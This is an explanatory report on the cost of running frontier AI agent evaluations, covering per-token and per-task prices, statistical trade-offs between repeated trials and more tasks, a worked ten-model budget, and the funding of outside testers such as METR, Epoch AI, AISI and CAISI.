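| Cost of 500 rollouts | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Cost per success, if success rises from 40% to 80% | $25 | $25 |

If a new model's price per token is half that of its predecessor but it uses four times as many tokens, a run costs twice as much. If it also succeeds twice as often, the cost per success stays the same. That is fine for someone buying completed work, but an evaluator with $5,000 can afford only half as many runs.

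A fourfold increase in tokens needs only about twice as many turns, because the agent rereads its history on each one. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) compares two models on AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects. Grok 4.6 took about 53 turns per task and read 0.5 billion input tokens, while Claude Opus 5 took about 103 turns and read 2.0 billion. (The wording suggests that these are tokens per task, but 2 billion tokens in 103 turns would be 19 million per turn, and Claude models can read at most a million at once. They must be totals for the whole test.)

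The price of a run has risen with some recent model changes and fallen with others. The costs of the OpenAI models in the next table come from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026), and Artificial Analysis gives GPT-6 Astra's price increase in a separate article. The Fable figures come from an Artificial Analysis post included in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026).

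| Older model | Newer model | Change in token price | Change in cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | Down 50% | Down 47% |
| GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol | Cached input down 50%, the rest unchanged | Down 31% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Up 150% | Up 64% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Cached input down 75% | Up 20% |

A run with GPT-6 Astra cost only slightly more than one with GPT-5.6 Sol relative to the rise in price per token, so Astra must have used roughly a third fewer tokens. Fable 5.1 used more tokens than its predecessor, which probably explains why it cost more to run despite the cheaper cache. Anyone estimating from the price announcements alone would have predicted a decrease for Fable 5.1 and far too large an increase for Astra.

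### Artificial Analysis's bills

In early 2025, Artificial Analysis spent $2,767 to test OpenAI's o1 on seven benchmarks and $109 to test GPT-4o on the same ones. Most of the seven consisted of questions with a single answer and involved no agent. At o1's price of $60 per million output tokens, $2,767 covered at most 46 million output tokens. The same number from GPT-6.2 Sol would cost about $460.

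Artificial Analysis has since replaced nearly the whole test set. In September 2026, it removed GPQA Diamond because the benchmark no longer distinguished between the best models. It added harder tests in its place, including AA-Briefcase, whose tasks belong to multi-week projects with thousands of source files. In October, it released version 5 of the index, which added FrontierCode 2.0, a private coding benchmark, and Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 research tasks.

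Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the nine tests in version 5, with the number of tasks and repeats for each. Together they take 6,252 attempts. Most of these are still plain questions. The model can use tools in only 1,752 attempts, but those account for 70% of the score.

GPT-6 Astra's cost per task rose 3.7-fold in under three months because the tests changed, while its list price stayed at $10 for input and $50 for output. On September 3, the day the model was released, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gave a cost of $1.67 per task and $3,013 in total, only 9% more than o1 had cost. By September 29, after changes to the index, the cost per task was $3.26, and on version 5 of the index it is $6.24, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*.

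Claude Fable 5.2 costs $26.54 per task on version 5. Multiplying that by 6,252 attempts gives $166,000, which far overstates the cost of a run because the $26.54 is an average weighted by each test's share of the score. The 91 expensive tasks in AA-Briefcase therefore count as much as 3,000 short factual questions.

The token counts give a better estimate of the total. Fable 5.2 wrote 275 million output tokens, which cost $11,000 at $40 per million. It read 28.3 billion input tokens, which would cost $5,660 if all of it came from the cache at 20 cents per million. The bill was therefore at least $16,660. If 2% to 4% of the input was new and Artificial Analysis paid $10 per million to write it to the cache, the total was about $22,000 to $28,000. These figures exclude the cost of sandboxes and of the models that grade the answers.

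The estimate is 8 to 10 times o1's bill from about 20 months earlier, or growth of roughly 3.5 to 4 times a year. That is near the bottom of Gundlach and colleagues' range, and the harder tests account for a good part of the growth. The choice of model affects the bill about as much. Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-6 Astra used 1.68 billion input tokens and 54.3 million output tokens on the same version of the index, which comes to at least $4,400. The largest recent total it has published is $8,708 for Claude Opus 5.5 on the previous version, in *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*.

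The highest effort setting also makes the newest models look expensive. GPT-6 Astra costs $6.24 per task and scores 57 at maximum effort, compared with $1.42 and 43 at low effort. At the "high" setting, two steps below the maximum, it scores 55 and writes less than half as many output tokens, so an evaluator can save a lot of money by giving up two points.

### Repricing an old bill

To estimate the price of repeating an old run, an evaluator should start from that run's token counts, because providers don't change all their prices by the same percentage. New input and output are 20% cheaper with GPT-6.2 Astra than with GPT-6 Astra, but cached input is 60% cheaper, down from $1.00 to $0.40 per million tokens. The table shows what GPT-6 Astra's tokens on the index would cost at both sets of prices, treating all input as cached to keep the calculation simple.

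| | Tokens | At GPT-6 Astra's prices | At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 1.68 billion | $1,680 | $672 |
| Output | 54.3 million | $2,715 | $2,172 |
| Total | | $4,395 | $2,844 |

The total falls by 35%. Someone who took 20% off the old bill would budget $3,516, which is $672 too much. The gap would be bigger for a run with more rereading.

The same method helps explain why GPT-6.2 Sol is so much cheaper to run than GPT-6 Astra. Sol's prices are a fifth of Astra's for new input and output, and a tenth for cached input. At Sol's prices, the tokens Astra used would cost about $711, or 16% of the original $4,395. Sol's measured cost per task is about 15% of Astra's, so nearly all of the saving probably comes from lower prices rather than from using fewer tokens.

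In other cases, token use can change a lot. Epoch AI gives an example from FrontierMath, where o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold. An evaluator can't predict this kind of change by repricing an old run, and has to run the new model on a few of the tasks, compare its token counts with the old ones, and scale the repriced bill by the ratio.

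### When to wait for a cheaper model

Waiting saves money if any model of a given ability will do. A researcher comparing two scaffolds or checking whether a new benchmark works usually doesn't need the newest model. This is what a run with $10,000 in model fees would cost after a delay, at three of the rates given earlier:

| Yearly fall in cost | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
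|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold (Zhu, per token) | $8,300 | $6,900 | $4,800 |
| 5-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, low end) | $6,700 | $4,500 | $2,000 |
| 13-fold (Roodman and Bye) | $5,300 | $2,800 | $770 |

The savings apply only to model fees, so there is less reason to delay a benchmark in which agents train models on rented GPUs.

A cheaper model with the same overall score may be worse at a particular task. GPT-6.2 Sol equals GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index but not on Artificial Analysis's separate index of coding agents. In September, GPT-6.1 Sol was two points behind Astra on the coding index, and GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol. Someone who wants to repeat a coding study for less would need to check the cheaper model on coding tasks first.

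Waiting makes no sense when the result is needed for a decision about a particular model, such as whether it is safe to release or which model a company should buy. The result may be useful only briefly. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol after seven days, and METR's time-horizon measurements usually take at least one to two weeks, so a measurement begun on release day would probably have finished after the model was replaced. Results on an older model are still somewhat useful as a point on a trend, but they come too late to affect how anyone uses it.

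### Cottier's argument for testing early

In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (2025), Ben Cottier, who has studied AI prices at Epoch AI, argued that falling prices are a reason to spend more on early tests. He explained that reasoning models do better the more an evaluator spends on running them, so finding out what a new model can do is expensive. But once a model has reached some level of ability, the price of that ability drops quickly, and many more people can use it. An evaluator who waits for the lower price learns about a dangerous ability when it is already becoming widely available. Cottier expected thorough and timely testing to cost perhaps millions of dollars a year.

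The faster the price falls, the less warning an early test gives. Epoch AI imagines a task that AI can first complete for $50,000. If the task becomes widely affordable at $500, the price has to fall 100-fold. That takes about 13 months at 75-fold a year, 22 months at 13-fold and nearly three years at fivefold. Cottier's own range of 9- to 900-fold a year gives 8 to 25 months.

If Zhu is right that the price per completed task has stopped falling, the argument is much less urgent, because an expensive ability could stay expensive for years. Epoch AI also notes that cheap models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do especially well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere. Benchmark prices may therefore suggest that a difficult ability will become cheap in practice sooner than it will. A low price per run also doesn't mean that a model has the ability. In AISI's cyber tests, DeepSeek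 V4-Pro cost a seventieth as much as Claude Opus but made less progress.

But testing early only wastes part of an evaluation budget if the ability stays expensive, whereas waiting leaves less than three months to prepare if the price falls as fast as it did between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. For abilities that could do serious harm, Cottier's case for paying the early price remains sound even if the typical price falls much more slowly than that.

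## How many repeats to buy, and a full budget worked through

The cost of an evaluation depends on the number of rollouts as well as the price of each. Making one attempt at each task is cheapest and still common. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test of general-purpose agents, makes one attempt per condition at each of 24 tasks, so a single lucky attempt raises the main score by about 4.2 percentage points. METR makes six attempts at each task, and MirrorCode makes three. Whether the extra attempts are worth the money depends on how the score will be used.

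### The same agent with a different result

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much an agent's score varies when the same setup is run repeatedly. They tested three open-weight models in two scaffolds at two settings, running each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 points for the most consistent combination and 6.0 points for the least consistent. Someone who ran two equally good agents once each could easily see a three-point difference between them.

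The average can also stay stable while results on individual tasks vary a lot between runs. *SWE-agent* (2024), which introduced the scaffold of the same name, reports six runs with GPT-4 on a smaller set of software faults. Each run solved between 17.3% and 18.7% of the tasks, but 32.7% of the tasks were solved in at least one run.

The differences start early. In one pair of rollouts that Bjarnason and colleagues describe, the model wrote the same 93 tokens both times, then wrote that it would "search" for a piece of code in one rollout and "check" the source code in the other. In the first, it looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the task. Both rollouts ran at temperature zero, where a model always picks its most likely next token. Rounding differences on the provider's hardware can still change which token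 that is, so the setting doesn't make runs repeatable.

In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents finished some repeated runs but not others in 42% of the combinations of settings and task.

### Costs vary between trials too

Bai and colleagues found that two runs of the same agent on the same task could differ by up to 30-fold in total tokens, though on average the most expensive of an agent's four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest. The variation was largest on the most expensive tasks, which is a problem for anyone testing long ones.

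Accuracy rose a little from an agent's cheapest run to its second cheapest and then leveled off. Agents also went back to view and edit the same files far more often in the expensive runs.

The total cost of a large evaluation varies much less, in percentage terms, than the cost of one rollout. If the standard deviation of a rollout's cost is as large as the average cost, the average of 20 independent rollouts has a standard error of 22%, and the average of 500 has one of 4.5%. A few extreme rollouts can therefore badly distort a small pilot's estimate but have little effect on the final bill.

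Estimates made without running the agent are a poor substitute for a pilot. Bai and colleagues found that 6.7% of tasks that experts had rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. When they asked the agents to predict their own token use, the predictions were consistently too low, and their correlation with actual use never exceeded 0.39. For two older Claude models, making the prediction cost more than twice as much as doing the task.

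### More tasks or more trials

Repeats reduce one of two sources of error in a score. The first is the choice of tasks, since a different set might have been easier or harder. The second is luck within each task. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two for language-model tests in general, and Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, apply the same formula to agents. For *n* tasks with *k* trials each,

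> (standard error)² = between-task variance / *n* + within-task variance / (*n* × *k*)

Between-task variance measures how much the agent's chance of success differs from task to task, and within-task variance measures how much its results differ across repeats of the same task. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the score the agent would get on an unlimited supply of similar tasks. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the measured score.

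If a benchmark has 50 tasks, a between-task variance of 0.15 and a within-task variance of 0.10, running one trial per task gives a squared standard error of 0.15/50 + 0.10/50 = 0.005, so the standard error is 7.1 percentage points. Running eight trials per task costs eight times as much and gives 0.15/50 + 0.10/400 = 0.00325, or 5.7 points, which is only 1.4 points lower. Running 400 different tasks once each costs the same as the eight trials and gives a standard error of 2.5 points.

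| Design | Rollouts | Error, for similar tasks in general | Error, for these tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, 1 trial | 50 | 7.1 points | 4.5 points |
| 50 tasks, 8 trials | 400 | 5.7 points | 1.6 points |
| 400 tasks, 1 trial | 400 | 2.5 points | 1.6 points |

The last column leaves out the between-task term because the choice of tasks adds no error when those tasks are the only ones that matter. For example, if a company wants to know whether a new scaffold does better on its own 50 test cases, running eight trials instead of one cuts the error from 4.5 points to 1.6.

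The two variances in the example are realistic. Mustahsan and colleagues ran GPT-5 with web search 64 times on each of the hardest GAIA questions, and their results give a between-task variance of 0.160 and a within-task variance of about 0.094. In Bjarnason and colleagues' data, the median standard deviation of 1.5 points over 500 tasks implies a within-task variance of about 0.11.

A common mistake is to treat eight trials on each of 50 tasks as 400 independent results. This gives an error of 2.5 points instead of 5.7, which makes the score look more than twice as precise as it is. Mustahsan and colleagues give the formula for this pooled error early in their paper and later explain why it is wrong.

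Adding tasks doesn't always help as much as the formula suggests, and some benchmarks have no more tasks to add. In others, tasks come in related groups, so success on one predicts success on another. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error of one reading test. MirrorCode's 30 tasks come in pairs, one pair per program, so they probably provide less information than 30 unrelated tasks would.

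Testing each model in only a few scaffolds also limits how reliably a benchmark can rank models. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) measured this reliability using rollouts from HAL and another collection of agent benchmarks. A score of 1 means that the ranking reflects only lasting differences between models. Because evaluators had tried each model in so few scaffolds, even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise a benchmark's reliability by at most about 0.10. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. These are projections from a statistical model, and they apply to ranking models. For ranking fixed pairs of model and scaffold, existing data already have a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99.

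### Comparing two models

Most evaluators want to know which of two agents is better. If both attempt the same tasks, Miller recommends subtracting their results task by task, which removes the variation in task difficulty that affects both agents. Suppose both agents have the variances above, and their chances of success have a correlation of 0.5 across tasks. With 50 tasks and one trial per task, the standard error of the difference is 10.0 points when comparing overall scores and 8.4 points when comparing task by task, which requires no extra runs.

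Repeats also become more useful, because less between-task variance remains. Eight trials reduce the 8.4 points to 5.9, but running 400 tasks once is still better, at 3.0 points.

Small differences are expensive to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median variation they saw, an evaluator needs about nine full runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified. Detecting a one-point improvement takes 36 runs of each. At HAL's median of about $5 per task on that benchmark, nine runs of two agents would cost $45,000, and 36 would cost $180,000. These runs compare the agents only on the benchmark's 500 tasks.

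### Measuring consistency

Sometimes the goal is to measure the variation between runs. If an agent will process refunds with nobody checking, its owner needs to know how consistently it gets the same case right. This requires repeating each case, however many tasks the benchmark has.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. Two agents that both average 60% on a single run can have very different pass^8 scores. If an agent always passes the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest, its pass^8 is 60%. If it instead has a 60% chance on every task, its pass^8 is 0.6⁸, or 1.7%.

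*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k along with a benchmark of customer-service tasks. In its best-known result, which *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites, pass^k fell from about 60% on one attempt to 25% on eight. The models tested are long out of date, but newer ones still vary between attempts.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, but only 17.6% on all 20 attempts (pass^20). GPT-6 Astra came fifth on average success, at 58.3%, but second on pass^20, at 46.9%. Someone choosing an agent for unsupervised work could therefore pick the wrong one from the average scores. Measuring this took 10,140 rollouts per model, which would cost more than $10,000 even at $1 each.

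*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested 15 models from early 2024 to mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted every task on GAIA and on part of τ-bench five times. The study scored consistency on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeeded. A task passed or failed all five times scores 1, and one passed three times scores 0.04. Consistency was low for every model, and overall reliability improved only slightly over the two years. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The study used one scaffold per benchmark, so another scaffold might give different results.

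Estimating pass^*k* requires at least *k* trials of each task, and more trials give a better estimate. If an agent passes a task in 8 of 10 attempts, the estimate of pass^5 is the share of possible groups of five attempts that contain no failure, which is 56 out of 252, or 22%. Mustahsan and colleagues found that their own measure of consistency settled after 8 to 16 trials on the easier GAIA questions and about 32 on the hardest.

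### The $320,000 estimate

*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the cost of a statistically credible version of HAL, with eight repeats of everything, at roughly $320,000. That figure is HAL's $40,000 multiplied by eight, not a reported expense.

The multiplication is sound, since model fees grow in proportion to the number of rollouts. The estimate leaves out machine time, which would also grow eightfold, from roughly $2,200 to $17,000. But few evaluators would want to repeat all of HAL's full runs, because many were both more expensive and less accurate than others on the same benchmark. Without the two most expensive models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the estimate falls to about $173,000.

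Eight repeats are also the wrong purchase for some benchmarks. For the price of eight trials on its 50 SWE-bench tasks, HAL could run 400 of the full 500 tasks once each, as in the worked example above. But repeats are the only way to get a more precise score on TAU-bench Airline, which has only 50 tasks. Rabanser and colleagues kept just 26 of them because the others contained errors.

Rabanser and colleagues used a more selective design in their own study. They ran each of 15 models five times on 191 unmodified tasks, for a total of 14,325 rollouts, fewer than HAL's original 21,730. They then ran more with reworded instructions, simulated faults and altered data formats.

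### A budget for ten models

Suppose an evaluator has written 100 private tasks and wants to test ten models on them, measuring both average success and consistency over five attempts. Each model needs 100 × 5 = 500 rollouts. Rollouts averaged $10 each in AISI's tests with a 50-million-token limit, and at that rate each model would cost $5,000. At $85 per rollout, AISI's figure for a 100-million-token run with Claude Opus, each model would cost $42,500. Both per-rollout costs already include the discount for cached input, so applying it again would understate the budget.

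The budget should start with a pilot that runs each model twice on 20 tasks covering the full range of lengths. The 40 rollouts per model give a rough average cost, which could easily be off by a third. They also show how often the software crashes and whether the token budget is cutting off attempts that were about to succeed.

The same pilot gives a first estimate of the two variances. Half the share of tasks on which the two trials disagree is an estimate of the within-task variance. If they disagree on 4 of the 20 tasks, it is 0.10. With an average score of 50%, the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which leaves 0.15 between tasks. The evaluator can then compare designs before paying for one:

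| Design | Cost at $10 | Cost at $85 | Error, similar tasks | Error, these tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, 1 trial | $1,000 | $8,500 | 5.0 points | 3.2 points |
| 100 tasks, 2 trials | $2,000 | $17,000 | 4.5 points | 2.2 points |
| 100 tasks, 5 trials | $5,000 | $42,500 | 4.1 points | 1.4 points |
| 500 tasks, 1 trial | $5,000 | $42,500 | 2.2 points | 1.4 points |

An evaluator who wants only an average score should stop at two trials. The next three trials cost $3,000 to $25,500 per model and reduce the error by 0.4 points. The 500-task design is a much better way to estimate the average, if the evaluator has that many tasks. The fifth trial is worth buying here because this evaluator wants to measure consistency.

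The full budget adds these assumptions:

- **Restarts.** The evaluator reruns 10% of the main set after crashes and provider errors. The real rate varies a lot. HAL's logs showed environmental errors in roughly 40% of runs on two benchmarks, though many of those runs wouldn't need a restart.
- **Discarded runs.** The evaluator throws away and repeats another 20%, because of a faulty task, a bug in the scaffold or a leaked answer.
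- **Machines.** A sandbox costs 20 cents an hour. The cheaper rollouts take two hours and the more expensive ones ten.
- **Grading.** A judge model reads 200,000 tokens per cheaper rollout and 600,000 per expensive one, at $5 per million, which comes to $1 and $3.
- **Staff.** One person spends a week on setup and a week on each model, at $150 an hour.

| | One model, $10 | One model, $85 | Ten models, $10 | Ten models, $85 |
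|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 40 rollouts | $400 | $3,400 | $4,000 | $34,000 |
| Main set, 500 rollouts | $5,000 | $42,500 | $50,000 | $425,000 |
| Restarts, 50 rollouts | $500 | $4,250 | $5,000 | $42,500 |
| Discarded, 100 rollouts | $1,000 | $8,500 | $10,000 | $85,000 |
| Machines | $276 | $1,380 | $2,760 | $13,800 |
| Grading | $690 | $2,070 | $6,900 | $20,700 |
| Staff | $12,000 | $12,000 | $66,000 | $66,000 |
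| **Total** | **$19,866** | **$74,100** | **$144,660** | **$687,000** |

Simple multiplication for ten models gave $50,000 for the cheaper evaluation and $425,000 for the more expensive one. The full budgets are 2.9 and 1.6 times as much, respectively. Staff account for 46% of the cost of the cheaper evaluation and 10% of the cost of the other, so a lower token price helps the cheaper one much less.

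The total excludes the cost of GPUs, task writing and a human baseline. If every ten-hour rollout needed an H100 at $2.50 an hour, the 690 rollouts per model would add $17,250. If each task takes a person 20 hours, as the exercise behind the $85 figure does, one human attempt at all 100 tasks would cost $240,000 at $120 an hour.

Assuming a correlation of 0.5, as before, two of these models would have to differ by about nine points for the evaluator to be confident that one is better at tasks of this kind. A difference of about four points would be enough to be confident that one is better on these 100 tasks alone.

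### Where spending limits belong

The most important limit is the one on each rollout, because a single stuck agent can cost many times the average. The scaffold has to enforce this limit and should check it before every model call. *GateTruth* (2026), which describes a chip-design benchmark, points out that a scaffold can't interrupt a long call if it checks only between calls, so the agent can overshoot its budget. At $40 per million tokens, one reply of 100,000 tokens costs $4. Limiting the length of each reply and the running time of each command keeps the overshoot small.

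A limit on the rollout can lower the score, and it affects some agents more than others. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that the weakest agents on Terminal-Bench ran out of time more often than they submitted wrong answers. Grading the work an agent has done by the time it reaches the limit recovers some of the loss. In the same data, 11.8% of attempts that ran out of time passed.

*TwinLab-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in simulated laboratories, took the eight failed Claude Opus 5.5 runs that had used at least 90% of their budget and repeated them with twice the budget. Two passed. This suggests that the limit was too tight for some tasks, but the second attempts may also have succeeded by luck. Repeating the same eight tasks with the original budget would have separated the two explanations.

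McFadyen and colleagues note that published evaluations are hard to compare because they set limits in different units, such as output tokens, turns or hours. A time limit also penalizes a model when its provider is slow. Mustahsan and colleagues stopped any attempt that reached 120 seconds and counted it as wrong, while Rabanser and colleagues allowed ten minutes on GAIA. A limit on total tokens avoids this problem, with a generous time limit added to stop commands that hang.

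A second limit belongs on the account that pays for the whole evaluation. It protects against faults that affect every rollout, such as a scaffold that breaks the cache or endlessly retries a failed call. If 500 rollouts average $10 each but can reach $60, the expected cost is $5,000 and the worst case is $30,000. An account limit of $7,500 allows for ordinary variation but stops the job long before it reaches $30,000.

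If the account limit stops the job, the finished rollouts will tend to be the short ones. Failures tend to run longer than successes, so a score based only on finished rollouts will probably be too high. The evaluator can lose less precision by completing one trial of every task before starting the next round of trials. If the money runs out after 300 of the 500 rollouts, that order leaves 100 tasks with three trials each and a standard error of 4.3 points. Completing all five trials of each task in turn leaves 60 tasks and a standard error of 5.3 points.

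The evaluator also needs to set a rule for restarts before the first result comes in. *Benchmarks as Software* counts passes, wrong answers and timeouts, and excludes attempts that ended in an infrastructure error. This can distort the score if crashes are more common on long tasks, so rerunning the crashed attempts is safer. Ordinary failures should never get a second attempt, because retrying them turns an average success rate into something closer to pass@2.

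### What early stopping can distort

A scaffold can save money by stopping rollouts that seem unlikely to succeed. An obvious warning sign is the repeated file views and edits that Bai and colleagues found in expensive runs. But some agents that repeat themselves eventually succeed, and a rule that stops them will lower the score. The evaluator can test a rule on the pilot by letting every rollout continue and counting how many successes the rule would have prevented. A low cost can also mean that the agent gave up early, as Llama 4 Maverick apparently did in *GateTruth*, where its median cost was near zero and it met none of its eight objectives.

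Stopping the trials on a task after its first success is fine for finding out whether the agent can ever do the task, but it is a bad way to measure the average success rate. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance on every task and gets up to five attempts, ending at the first success. Half the tasks then have a record of one success in one attempt, a quarter have one in two, and so on. Averaging these per-task success rates gives 69% instead of 50%. Stopping early also makes pass^5 impossible to measure directly, because a task that the agent has passed once gets no further attempts.

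An evaluator comparing two models can stop the comparison once the answer is clear. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) replays completed benchmark results to see when a subset of tasks leads to the same decision as the full set. A stopping rule that accounts for variance needs an estimate of it from a pilot or earlier results. The evaluator also has to fix the rule in advance. Someone who checks after every batch and stops as soon as the difference passes the usual 5% significance threshold will find a difference between equally good models much more than 5% of the time.

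## Which organizations can pay for frontier agent evaluation

The ten-model evaluation budgeted above costs between $145,000 and $687,000, and it goes out of date when the next models appear. The companies that build the models can easily pay that. It is less clear who else can, which matters because a company's tests of its own product are more credible if outsiders can check them.

### The argument that cost keeps outsiders away

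The EvalEval Coalition argues in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* that when academic groups, government safety institutes and journalists try to test frontier agents, they now run out of money before they reach technical limits. It notes that a single GAIA run can cost more than a graduate student's annual travel budget. A publishable study might compare six models with three runs each, which at $9,500 per PaperBench run comes to $171,000. Universities don't normally set aside research computing money for that. If only the large AI companies can afford statistically reliable results, the people who build the systems will also be the ones evaluating them, unless someone else covers the cost.

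The travel comparison holds for very few runs. It relies on the $2,829 outlier, while the median GAIA run on the same leaderboard cost $122. The top-scoring run cost $178, according to Princeton University's *HAL*, which would hardly pay for a night in a conference hotel. The best agent run on each of HAL's nine benchmarks cost $1,166 in all, taking the cheaper of two that tied on TAU-bench. (The team only knew which runs were best after paying for many others, so that is the price of repeating the winners and not of finding them.)

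Universities have paid bills of this size before. HELM, a test of 30 language models that Stanford released in 2022, cost roughly $100,000 in fees and GPU time by EvalEval's account, 2.5 times as much as HAL. Researchers later found they could cut HELM's computing 100- to 200-fold and get nearly the same ranking, which brings the bill down to $500 to $1,000. The cost of agent benchmarks can't be cut nearly as much. Ndzomga's method, which keeps only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts passed, cuts it by a factor of 2 to 3.5, so HAL would still cost $11,000 to $20,000.

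A team with little money can test open-weight models instead, some of which cost about a dollar for a very long rollout. AISI found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. That makes them good enough for studying scaffolds or how much scores vary between runs, but not for finding out what a company's newest closed model can do.

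EvalEval's argument is stronger for repeated runs, long tasks and benchmarks in which agents train models. Tom Adamczewski, who developed MirrorCode, said on Epoch AI's podcast that running a test with one very large output might cost tens of thousands of dollars. He gave the example of an Anthropic project in which agents wrote a C compiler, and mentioned a computing cost of $20,000. Few research groups could pay that much for a single attempt with each new model.

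### What a year of testing costs

Cottier's 2025 estimate of millions of dollars a year comes from a short talk and has no breakdown, but the order of magnitude looks right. Repeating the $687,000 evaluation every quarter to keep up with new models would cost about $2.7 million a year.

In 2026, IFP, a Washington think tank, made a more detailed estimate for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's office for testing advanced AI. It estimated that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to do everything the administration asks of it in the AI Action Plan, or $26 million for a minimal version.

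IFP estimated how many people each job would take and budgeted about $350,000 per technical employee, including overheads. It added support staff and 10% for other overhead, then set contracting at 10% of that subtotal and computing at 8%. The staff who develop evaluations and standards would cost $24.6 million, and the roughly 39 people who monitor the field and run the evaluations would cost $13.7 million.

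IFP's percentages imply a computing budget, though it doesn't state one in dollars. If $84 million is 118% of the subtotal, the subtotal is $71 million and the computing budget is $5.7 million, or about $1.8 million for the minimal version. Computing alone therefore costs millions a year, as Cottier expected, and a full institute costs about 15 times as much.

The assumed 8% may be too low for an institute that tests agents on long tasks. In July 2026, the UK's AISI warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" and that cheaper ones risk understating what a model can do, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Model fees make up most of the $687,000 budget, and staff only a tenth. But most of CAISI's staff would be doing other work, such as building tests, writing standards and briefing officials.

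### Nonprofits

METR took in $13.6 million in 2024, nearly all of it from donations, and spent $8.2 million, according to its tax filing in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. Half of the spending went to salaries. METR has hired since then, so it probably spends more now. The same testing would cost another organization more than METR's accounts show, because AI companies give METR free tokens.

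Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $600,000 grant from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving in July 2026 for Epoch AI's "compute budget". At the earlier estimate of $22,600 to $86,000 per model, the grant would pay for testing about 7 to 26 models on MirrorCode if Epoch AI spent it on nothing else. In October, Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI another $22.7 million for general support.

Epoch AI also does paid work, including for companies whose models it tests, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that it doesn't subsidize its clients, and it puts any profit mainly into public research.

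### Government institutes

The UK's AISI is the best-funded of the outside testers whose budgets are available here. DSIT (2025), its parent department, planned to give it £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million a year for the next four years. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million, which Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts to $161 million. If the new money covers the three financial years to 2029/30, it raises the budget by two thirds, to £100 million a year.

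AISI's budget seems inconsistent with EvalEval's claim that safety institutes run out of money first. AISI's full cyber evaluation costs at most about $32,100 per model, so testing 50 models a year that way would cost at most about $1.6 million, or 2% of its planned budget before the increase.

The claim fits CAISI better. Its appropriation was $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026). IFP puts the total at about $15 million by adding part of a loan from a federal technology fund. IFP also calculates that the US would have to spend $850 million a year to match the UK's spending on AISI as a share of the government budget.

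CAISI may get more money. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) describes a request to raise its budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027, slightly more than IFP's minimal version. A bill in the House would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million and proposed that figure in an amendment, but he withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say exactly what the work would cost. Congress still had to settle the year's funding, and the stopgap law that kept agencies running was due to expire on December 11, 2026, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

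### Commercial testers and model developers

Commercial testers such as Artificial Analysis, Irregular and the security company Gray Swan can recover the cost of a test from customers. Artificial Analysis's bill for Claude Fable 5.2, roughly $22,000 to $28,000 by the estimate above, is an ordinary business expense for a company that sells information about models, though it would be a lot for a university group. But customers pay for the information they want, which may not be what the public most needs, and they may not want the results published.

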